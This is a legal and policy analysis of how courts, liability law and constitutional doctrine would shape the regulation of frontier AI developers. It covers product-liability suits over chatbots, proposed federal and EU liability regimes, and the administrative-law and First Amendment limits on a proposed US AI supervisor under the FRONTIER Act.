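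In the best-known ruling on AI, from May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims focused on specific design features. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge also let claims continue against Google as a component maker because the mother alleged that it had helped integrate its models into the app. That part of the ruling matters to frontier developers because many other companies build on their models.

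The ruling is a weak precedent. It came from a trial judge early in the case, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it, as Scenarica notes in *The Warning Label*. It also didn't address Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* suggests developers may find that defence harder to use if courts treat their models as products.

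The next important rulings may come from San Francisco, where a court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". The families were still pursuing their case on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

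Lawsuits over social media have also left unsettled whether software is a product. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a design claim against Meta because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state decided to examine each feature separately. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. That verdict encourages people suing AI companies, but a jury can find negligence without deciding that software is a product.

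The teacher's claim would be harder than most of these because information caused her injury. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims from two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. OpenAI made a related argument in October 2026, when it asked a court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. As far as public reports show, no judge had ruled on that argument by early December.

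The teacher would therefore do better to base her claim on a missing safeguard than on the model's answers. National Law Review notes that design-defect law fits generative AI awkwardly, since developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. But she would not need to explain the answer if a filter on biological questions would have blocked it. The skipped test would help explain why the developer never installed the filter, though it would not itself be a defect.

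Constitutional objections could still defeat the plaintiff's claim. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, which would block most negligence claims as well. The Florida judge was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

### Proposals to change the rules

Victims cannot sue under the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois. Only public officials can enforce the safety duties in these three laws, although some employees in California can sue over retaliation. A victim can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and point to the violation. But the laws mostly require developers to follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves, and a court might hesitate to treat a company's own promise as a standard set by the legislature.

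The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 would have let people sue when AI models "breach privacy, violate civil rights, or otherwise cause cognizable harms", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. Cognizable harms are those that courts recognise. The framework did not specify what victims would have to prove, so it would have left the teacher's problem with causation to Congress or the courts.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of such a harm. If a violation caused serious harm, the attorney general could have sought damages, including punitive damages. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated the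 risks and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. Skipping a test would have weakened the developer's case on both points. The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but it preserved their existing rights.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would help the teacher more. The bill, U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), defines every AI system as a product, which would end the argument over whether AI is a product or a service. Victims could sue in federal court, and developers could be liable even for misuse that was reasonably foreseeable. If a product violated a safety statute, the court would have to treat it as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce.

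The teacher would still have to prove proximate cause. The developer might also argue that the product itself did not violate the statute, which required the company to run a test but set no rules for how the model must behave. Congress could rule out that argument by adding that a model released without a required test counts as defective. The bill would let courts infer a defect from circumstantial evidence, but that helps mainly with accidents of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

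The bill would cover lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* describes this as a possible due process problem. Like the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, it will expire in January unless Congress passes it first. A similar state bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, followed in February 2026.

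The European Commission came closest to a presumption of causation with the AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022. The directive would have let a court presume that a company's breach of duty caused an AI system's output if the duty was meant to prevent the damage and the breach had probably influenced the output. The victim would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. The preamble also suggested that the directive was not meant for cases in which an AI system only advised a person who then caused harm, so it might not have helped the teacher at all. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

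A different EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, is due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage the victim suffered. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. These rules would help a European victim of the outbreak, but she would first have to persuade a court that skipping a test made the model itself non-compliant.

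Law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that nobody can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. The proposals above do not address this problem. Weil wants courts to make developers pay for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident of a related kind.

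Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 billion, but the developer could never pay for the catastrophe. Suppose the model also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident that shows the same danger. If the developer owed an extra $10 billion after such an accident, its expected cost would also be $1 billion, and it would have the right incentive to be careful.

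Under Weil's plan, a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error would change the award by $9 billion or more. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour and rarely let them exceed nine times the ordinary damages. Weil accepts that the law would have to change. His plan would also do nothing about a danger that didn't cause smaller accidents first.

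### Safe harbours for developers that pass

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it has followed specified rules. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed giving developers a defence against certain injury claims if state-approved private bodies had certified their models. Supporters of this approach hope developers will volunteer for strict assessments to get the protection.

In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full pre-market approval of a medical device protects its maker from most state lawsuits over its design. A year later it held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not stop patients from suing the drug's maker over inadequate warnings. The protection for device makers rests on tests that specialists understand fairly well. AI tests are much less mature, so the drug rule seems the better model for now.

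Anthropic similarly argues that compliance with a federal regime should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for narrower ones. Fatima Faisal Khan, who annotated OpenAI's plan, calls this position "a stance rather than a standard", because it doesn't say who could sue or how careful a developer must be. The AI LEAD Act would let a court consider compliance as evidence without treating it as a complete defence.

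Safe harbours would be especially risky alongside the FRONTIER Act, which would already protect private verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. If Congress also protected developers that passed a verifier's assessment, people harmed after a careless assessment might have nobody to sue.

### Liability as a substitute for a supervisor

Some critics of a new agency, including Hawley in 2023, have suggested relying on lawsuits instead. Liability has advantages. Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, and expecting to pay for accidents gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Liability also doesn't require anyone to list every dangerous capability in advance. Plaintiffs can obtain internal documents that a poorly staffed supervisor might never request, and a company can't easily win over every judge and jury.

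But liability works badly for the largest disasters. If a pathogen killed a million people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. A developer can't pay more than it has, so it has no more financial reason to prevent that outcome than one that would just bankrupt it. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the damages judgment-proof. The AI LEAD Act would let victims turn to the business that deployed the model if the developer was insolvent, but a hospital or software company is unlikely to have trillions of dollars either.

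Insurance could help with medium-sized losses, since an insurer can charge a careless developer more. But insurers have little data on AI accidents. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover as it might need, and adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Sellers reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and discloses that insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

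Congress faced the same difficulty with nuclear power. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor site must carry private insurance, now about $500 million, and the owners of all the reactors share the cost of a larger accident. Together these layers provide roughly $16 billion. In return, the act limits what the companies have to pay. A pool of about five frontier developers would be smaller, but it would give each of them a reason to object when another skipped a test. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) also argues for government help to build an AI insurance market, mainly so that more businesses feel able to use AI.

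Courts are slow as well. The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. The Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million in 2008. An AI developer could release dozens of models in 19 years. Khan also says of catastrophic harms that liability afterwards "does not undo the event".

Private plaintiffs are trying to act sooner. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and asks for court orders instead of damages. If the groups succeed, a judge with no technical staff will have to do a supervisor's job, deciding which precautions are good enough and checking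 that five companies take them.

After an engineered epidemic, hindsight might lead a jury to condemn a developer that had made a reasonable decision. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologist Kim Kamin and the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those deciding beforehand thought the precaution was worth its cost, but 57% of those told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking it.

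If an assessment is required, a jury can ask whether the developer ran a particular test instead of guessing how dangerous the model looked at the time. But somebody has to specify the test before the accident, and victims have to find out that the developer skipped it, which they might never do without a supervisor's records.

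## What US courts require of an agency's statute and structure

A developer can ask a federal court to overturn a supervisor's decision by arguing that Congress never gave the agency the power it used, that the official in charge doesn't validly hold the job, or that the agency skipped part of the required procedure. None of these arguments requires the developer to show that its model is safe, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has made several of them easier to win.

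### Old statutes and new powers

In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on power plants' emissions that assumed a shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power. It relied on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act about the "best system of emission reduction", which it had previously taken to mean cleaner equipment or better practices at each plant. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the section did not authorise these limits. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress, rather than vague wording in an old law, to claim a power of great economic and political importance.

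A 1977 law lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency caused by a foreign threat. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that this law did not authorise any tariffs. President Trump had used it to put tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner and, for a time, 145% on most Chinese goods. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

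The six justices in the majority gave different reasons for the ruling. Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine, partly because no President had used the law to impose tariffs in half a century. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the majority as sharply divided over the doctrine.

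An agency that tried to supervise frontier AI under an old statute could lose under the major questions doctrine or on an ordinary reading of the statute. If the FTC used its power over unfair practices to require tests of whether AI models can help make biological weapons, it would be claiming a new and very important power from vague words, which the doctrine disfavors. A judge who disliked the doctrine might still conclude that a consumer protection law doesn't cover bioweapons.

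The Commerce Department would have a better chance with export controls, because its 2018 statute explicitly covers emerging technologies. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. Chief Justice Roberts rejected any exception for emergency laws in the tariff case, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The June letter that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market might therefore have survived a major questions challenge. It could still have failed on the simpler ground that using a model isn't the same as exporting it.

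*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) treats the Fable episode as a reason for new legislation, because officials had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI and the company got no due process. A specific statute would largely remove the major questions problem. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, for example, expressly lets the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a frontier model, so a judge wouldn't have to guess whether Congress meant to grant that power.

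### Who decides what the statute means

Even a new statute will have gaps. From 1984, under the *Chevron* case, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It held that judges must work out the best reading of a statute themselves, though they may give weight to an agency's expertise. In that case, federal law let officials require some fishing boats to carry observers, but didn't make clear whether herring crews had to pay for them. The fisheries agency decided that they did, at up to about $710 a day, and the Court did not decide whether the agency was right.

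The FRONTIER Act has a gap in how it enforces a verifier's recommendations. Suppose a private verifier recommends that a very large developer install a better filter on biological questions. The July bill gives the developer 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendation, and the developer can be fined if it files no description. But no provision plainly requires it to install the filter.

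The Under Secretary for AI Security might try to fill the gap with a rule. The bill text from Rep. Trahan's office calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But the phrase appears in a list of rules about licensing verifiers, and developers don't hold those licences. The developer's lawyers would surely also cite the office's summary, which describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". Before 2024 a court might have deferred to the Under Secretary, but now it would choose the best reading, which is probably that the phrase covers only verifiers.

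The Under Secretary would have a stronger legal basis for a rule about developers' safety frameworks. The bill expressly lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for those frameworks, and developers can be fined for breaking their own. A rule could require each framework to include a promise to fix the problems a verifier finds. A developer might challenge that too, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding one sentence to the bill. Bullock similarly thought the June draft needed a clear enforcement provision, because courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their rulemaking powers broadly.

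The July bill also has plain drafting errors. It refers several times to lettered subsections of its definitions, although the definitions are numbered. A court could work out what Congress meant, but a supervisor with powerful opponents shouldn't have to depend on a court to do so.

### How much Congress can leave to the agency

Congress can't avoid these disputes by telling a supervisor to do whatever it thinks best. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine a statute must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement has been easy to meet in practice. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws under the doctrine in only two cases, both in 1935.

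In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of broad delegation hoped the Supreme Court would set a stricter test for laws that delegate power to agencies. The FCC charges telephone companies for a fund, worth more than $8 billion a year, that subsidises service for rural areas, schools and people on low incomes. The statute sets no rate or maximum, but requires the support to be "sufficient". The Court upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that "sufficient" prevents the FCC from raising much less or much more than the programme needs.

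The FRONTIER Act's main standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", would probably pass too. The bill defines it as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. That is more guidance than Congress gave the FCC for licensing radio stations, which was to serve the "public interest", a standard the Court upheld in 1943.

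But the definition leaves a lot to judgment. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of 1,000 lives. A developer could argue that the model passes the test because its medical research would save 2,000. The verifier or the Under Secretary might reasonably think that an extreme disaster should count for more than its expected toll, and the bill doesn't settle whether it should.

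A court uneasy about such wording is more likely to narrow it than to strike it down. In 1980 the Supreme Court considered a workplace rule that cut the legal limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. The statute allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Four justices read this as requiring officials to first show a significant risk at the existing limit, and the rule was invalidated because they had not done so. An AI supervisor might have to make a similar finding before tightening its rules, which would be hard while tests for dangerous capabilities remain immature.

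The Constitution also limits what Congress can hand to private bodies. In the telephone case, a private company calculated the charges, but the Court accepted this because the FCC made the final decisions. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers likewise seem safe because they only assess and report, while public officials issue orders and bring lawsuits. Google's plan for an industry-funded body is more open to challenge. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA, Google's model for that body, from expelling a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A similar AI body would probably need federal review before it could force a developer to stop work, and a later government veto might come too late.

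### Whether the limits are overstated

Some scholars think Congress worries about these limits more than it should. The Regulatory Review's essay calls the major questions doctrine "more tenuous" after the tariff case, because the government lost without a majority adopting the doctrine. On the day of the *Loper Bright* ruling, the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule argued that judges could rebuild much of the old deference under another name. The Court had said that Congress may still give an agency discretion, for instance with the words "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges would then check only that the agency stayed within the authority Congress gave it and reasoned sensibly.

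Recent cases give some support for applying old statutes to new technology when the wording fits. In March 2025, seven Supreme Court justices upheld a rule that applied a 1968 gun law to kits for making untraceable guns at home. The technology was new, but the statute already covered objects that people could readily convert into guns.

The critics are probably right that a carefully written AI statute would survive a court challenge, but they are less persuasive about the delay that litigation could cause. The Supreme Court suspended EPA's climate plan in February 2016, more than six years before it ruled on the agency's authority, and the plan never took effect. A developer that got a rule suspended for even two years might release several generations of models in the meantime. Precise wording would make such a suspension harder to obtain, because a judge usually has to think that the challenger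 will win before suspending a rule.

### Who can dismiss the supervisor

In 2023, supporters of an independent AI commission relied on a precedent that is no longer good law. The table shows how the Supreme Court's view of protecting officials from dismissal has changed.

| Case | What happened | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Myers v. United States* (1926) | President Wilson fired a postmaster without the Senate's consent | The President can dismiss executive officers |
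| *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) | President Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner without giving a legal cause | Congress can protect FTC commissioners, because their work is not truly executive |
| *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) | A law firm refused the CFPB's demand for documents | Congress can't protect the CFPB's single director |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | President Trump fired two FTC commissioners over his administration's priorities | Congress can't protect FTC commissioners |

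In *Seila Law*, a firm under investigation challenged the CFPB director's protection from removal. If Congress unlawfully protected an AI commission's members from removal, a developer could bring the same challenge when the commission demanded its test results. The developer might gain little except delay, because the Court removed the director's protection and left the agency's powers in place. The dispute in *Seila Law* lasted more than three years.

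The Congressional Research Service quotes a broad test from the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), under which an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. Almost any AI supervisor would meet that test. The Federal Reserve kept its protection against removal the same day, in a ruling that the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls narrow. The Court found that the President had not let a Fed governor argue her case before he fired her.

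Congress might be able to protect officials at a body that only studied models from dismissal by the President, because the Court left open the possibility of such protection for officials who exercise no executive power. Congress could therefore try to separate testing from enforcement, with a protected board that tests models and publishes the results, and officials whom the President could dismiss deciding how to respond. Nobody knows whether courts would uphold this arrangement, especially if the law required developers to submit to the tests. It would at least make it harder for the White House to suppress unfavorable results.

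Congress would also find it hard to take power back from a supervisor that a President had misused. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that a President would probably veto a bill to reduce his own regulatory power, so Congress might need a two-thirds vote in both houses. An expiry date avoids this problem, because the power ends unless Congress renews it. But useful supervision would also end if Congress were deadlocked.

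Congress can still give an agency a permanent legal basis. *Congress moves at tech pace* compares two bodies that investigate accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, established by statute, has lasted for nearly sixty years. The Cyber Safety Review Board, based on an executive order, began work in 2022, and the government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. A statute doesn't guarantee that an agency will function, though. The CFPB has had one since 2010, and its leaders still tried to dismiss most of its staff in 2025.

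### Who can appoint the supervisor

The Constitution's Appointments Clause divides officials with significant authority into principal and inferior officers. The President must nominate principal officers, such as Cabinet secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. Inferior officers work under the supervision of someone the Senate has confirmed, and Congress can let a department head appoint them without the President or the Senate.

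The July FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary, so the appointment is valid only if the Under Secretary is an inferior officer. The Under Secretary would write binding rules and license verifiers, which is a lot of power for a subordinate, but the Secretary could apparently dismiss the Under Secretary at any time. *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned a panel whose recommendations determine which preventive treatments insurers must cover. The Supreme Court found that the panel's members were inferior officers because the Health Secretary could remove them at will and review their recommendations before they took effect.

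The July bill doesn't expressly let the Commerce Secretary review the Under Secretary's rules, which makes it slightly weaker. A developer could also object that the Constitution requires Congress to establish an office by law, and that this bill mentions the office only in its definitions. That objection would probably fail, because the definition provides for the appointment and other sections assign the duties. When the Supreme Court found in 2018 that the Securities and Exchange Commission had wrongly let its staff appoint an in-house judge, it ordered a new hearing before a different judge.

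Trahan's November revision would put a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary in charge. This would end the argument over whether the official was senior enough to need confirmation, but it could leave the job empty for a long time. Congress created the CFPB in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director, Richard Cordray, until July 2013. President Obama had installed him in January 2012 while the Senate was away. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that three appointments Obama made to the labour board on the same day as Cordray's were invalid. By then, Cordray had formally reapproved his earlier decisions in case a court threw them out.

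Congress could reduce this risk by giving the powers to the Commerce Secretary, "acting through" the new official, so that the Secretary could sign the first rules if the Senate was slow to confirm anyone. The House Science Committee (2026) used that wording in its bill on CAISI, which also expressly establishes the centre. Giving the Secretary the powers would further weaken the official's independence from the Secretary, but little of that independence remains after *Slaughter*.

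### Writing the rules in 180 days

The FRONTIER Act would require three sets of rules within 180 days, covering safety frameworks, verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger further duties. White House review alone could take all 180 days, because the office that reviews significant rules normally has up to 90 days for the proposal and another 90 for the final version.

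A faster schedule is possible in theory. The numbers below are invented, except for the 30 days of public comment, which is a typical minimum.

| Step | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the proposal and estimate its costs | 45 | 45 |
| White House review | 20 | 65 |
| Public comment | 30 | 95 |
| Read the comments, revise the rule and write replies | 55 | 150 |
| Second White House review | 20 | 170 |
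| Publish the final rule | 10 | 180 |

This assumes that experienced staff start work on the first day and write all three sets of rules at once. The July bill would create a new office without authorising any money to hire staff. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that 16 rules it examined from several agencies had taken about four years on average, and the quickest about one year.

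Agencies work slowly partly because courts check their reasoning. A judge can strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or failed to explain its choice. In June 2024 the Supreme Court suspended an EPA rule on air pollution that crosses state lines because the agency had probably not properly answered one concern raised in the comments. A rule for frontier developers could attract thousands of comments. The White House received more than 10,000 when it asked for ideas on AI policy in early 2025.

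Courts give agencies more room on difficult scientific questions. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that buried nuclear waste would not leak, and advised judges to be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Predictions about what an AI model might do seem to qualify. But a supervisor would still have to admit what it didn't know and explain why it acted anyway, which takes time to do well.

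Courts' review for arbitrariness also protects rules after a change of government. The Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in 1981, and the Supreme Court overturned the decision two years later because officials had not considered requiring only airbags. A President who wanted to drop a supervisor's safety rules would have to give good reasons and go through public comment. Biden's reporting requirement for developers lacked this protection because it rested on an executive order.

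If the Under Secretary missed the deadline, a developer or advocacy group could ask a court to order that the rules be issued, but judges usually respond by setting a new date. The Under Secretary could try to skip public comment by using the "good cause" exception in the ordinary rulemaking procedure, which the July bill applies. But courts interpret that exception narrowly and rarely accept a tight deadline as a sufficient reason.

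A better option is for Congress to expressly allow the agency to issue an interim rule before taking comments, as it did for dangerous pathogens. In June 2002 it gave health officials 180 days to write new safety and security rules for laboratories. They published an interim rule that December and replaced it with a permanent version in March 2005. An AI supervisor could do the same with basic requirements for safety frameworks, many of which developers already follow under California's law. Rules for licensing verifiers would benefit from a longer deadline and a full round of comments, because they are harder to write when the profession barely exists, and a mistake could let weak verifiers into the market.

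## Developers' constitutional rights against a regulator

A supervisor with a clear statute and a validly appointed head can still violate a developer's constitutional rights when it fines the company, makes it publish risk reports, searches its records or stops a release. Companies have most of the rights that a person could raise against those powers, but not the privilege against self-incrimination, so a developer can't refuse to report an incident on the grounds that the report would help prosecutors.

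### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal lawsuits of the kind that common-law courts used to hear. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied it to fines that an agency imposes itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, heard the case in-house, and fined him and his firm $300,000. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had a right to a jury because the fine was meant to punish him and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

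AT&T and Verizon then used the ruling to challenge FCC fines of about $57 million and $47 million, respectively, over their handling of customers' location data. They lost eight to one on 4 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC's fines survive because they aren't binding. A carrier can refuse to pay, and the FCC can't charge interest or hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the case from scratch, before a jury if the carrier wants one. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its penalties directly, for example from a person's wages.

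The July version of the FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by sending every civil penalty to court, which is what "enforceable by the Attorney General" means in practice in the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The developer can have a jury trial before it owes anything. Under a 1987 Supreme Court decision about water pollution, the jury decides whether the company broke the law, but the judge can set the penalty.

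Whether Congress could let the supervisor impose binding fines itself might depend on the offence. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let a federal agency fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules, which had no common-law equivalent. *Jarkesy* narrowed that decision but did not overrule it. A fine for skipping a test that only a statute requires looks similar to the one in *Atlas Roofing*, while a fine for lying about the test's results looks like the one in *Jarkesy*. A fine for careless security falls between them, since carelessness resembles the common-law claim of negligence.

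Congress could also copy the FCC's system and have the supervisor investigate, hear the developer's side and publish a proposed fine. Publication would name the developer as a violator even if it never paid. The carriers complained that this damaged their reputations, but the Court was not persuaded. Congress would have to copy the system's limits too. If the supervisor refused a developer's next licence because of an unpaid fine, the fine would become binding in practice, and the developer could then demand a jury trial.

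The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also let the agency file its own lawsuits rather than depend on the Justice Department to bring them.

Agencies don't generally need a jury to suspend a licence or order a company to stop doing something, because those measures aren't money penalties. The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind the states, so New York and Illinois can keep their $1,000-a-day registration penalties unless a developer persuades a state court that the state's own constitution requires a jury.

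### Whether a model is speech

The government needs a much better reason to restrict speech than to restrict a product. If releasing a model counts as speech, a licence requirement or halt order becomes far harder to defend.

The best-known case, *Bernstein*, concerned encryption. In the 1990s federal export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, to get a licence before he published the source code of an encryption program online. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled 2–1 that this violated the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other and that officials could refuse a licence more or less as they pleased. It also stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel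 could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The withdrawn opinion is not binding, though it is often cited as if it settled the question.

Two later decisions do bind courts in their regions. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The Second Circuit agreed in 2001 but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

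The case for protecting model weights as speech is weaker than the case for source code, because weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read as an explanation of anything. A developer would respond that it chose the training data and shaped the model's answers, much as an editor shapes an anthology. Elon Musk's company xAI makes a similar argument in its lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, calling the development of a model an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

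No appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Judges will most likely follow the DVD case and uphold a restriction aimed at a dangerous function, provided it doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. An order against a model that helps novices make pathogens should therefore survive, but an order against a model for expressing political opinions the regulator dislikes should fail because it would be aimed at ideas.

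A model's answers look more like speech than its weights do. In the Character.AI case, a Florida judge was not ready to call the chatbot's output protected speech, but still let the company assert its users' right to receive information. A frontier developer could do the same, whether or not the model itself counts as a speaker.

The government can restrict even protected speech if it has a strong enough reason. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training or expert advice to designated terrorist groups, including advice on peaceful ways to settle disputes. Congress could probably forbid developers from giving detailed help with biological weapons, though the 2010 case concerned known groups and an AI developer rarely knows who is asking.

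### When a licence or halt order is a prior restraint

A prior restraint forbids speech before it happens, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the judge was right. The case gives some support for restraining truly dangerous technical information, but it also shows that a restraint quickly becomes pointless once copies circulate.

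The constitutional limits on licensing depend on whether the license turns on the content of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a censor who wanted to ban a film to go to court promptly and prove the case there. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), permits that don't depend on what anyone says, such as those for large gatherings in a park, need only clear standards and normal access to the courts.

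The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would fail the film test because they put the burden of suing on the developer and usually prevent court review for up to 45 days. They would have a good chance of passing the park test, since the bill sets a standard and allows courts to review final orders. A judge who saw a halt order as a restriction on a dangerous tool would probably apply the park test.

The bill's registration rule is easier to defend than either. Under the text from Rep. Trahan's office, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. Although this resembles a licence, the statement covers only matters such as names, addresses and owners, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no authority to reject a developer because its model seems unsafe.

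A developer whose executives had angered the President with public criticism could make a much stronger speech claim than one based on its model, because the criticism is plainly speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials can't use their regulatory power to punish or suppress views they dislike. The developer would still have to prove that the criticism motivated the regulator's action, and a Secretary with genuine evidence of danger could deny it.

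The July bill makes that claim harder to bring in time. Before a final order, it lets courts hear claims that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. A claim that the Secretary used a valid power for revenge doesn't clearly fit that wording. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so they might hear it anyway. Congress could remove the doubt by letting courts hear, at that stage, any claim that a particular order is unconstitutional.

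### Making developers report risks

California, New York and Illinois rely heavily on making developers publish reports, and the law on compelled reports is changing quickly. The lenient rule, from *Zauderer* (1985), lets governments require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertising if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and isn't too burdensome. In that case, an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, and the Supreme Court let the state make him add that they might still owe court costs.

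The Court limited that rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required centres that oppose abortion to post notices about free or low-cost abortions provided by the state. The Court refused, by five votes to four, to apply *Zauderer* because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject.

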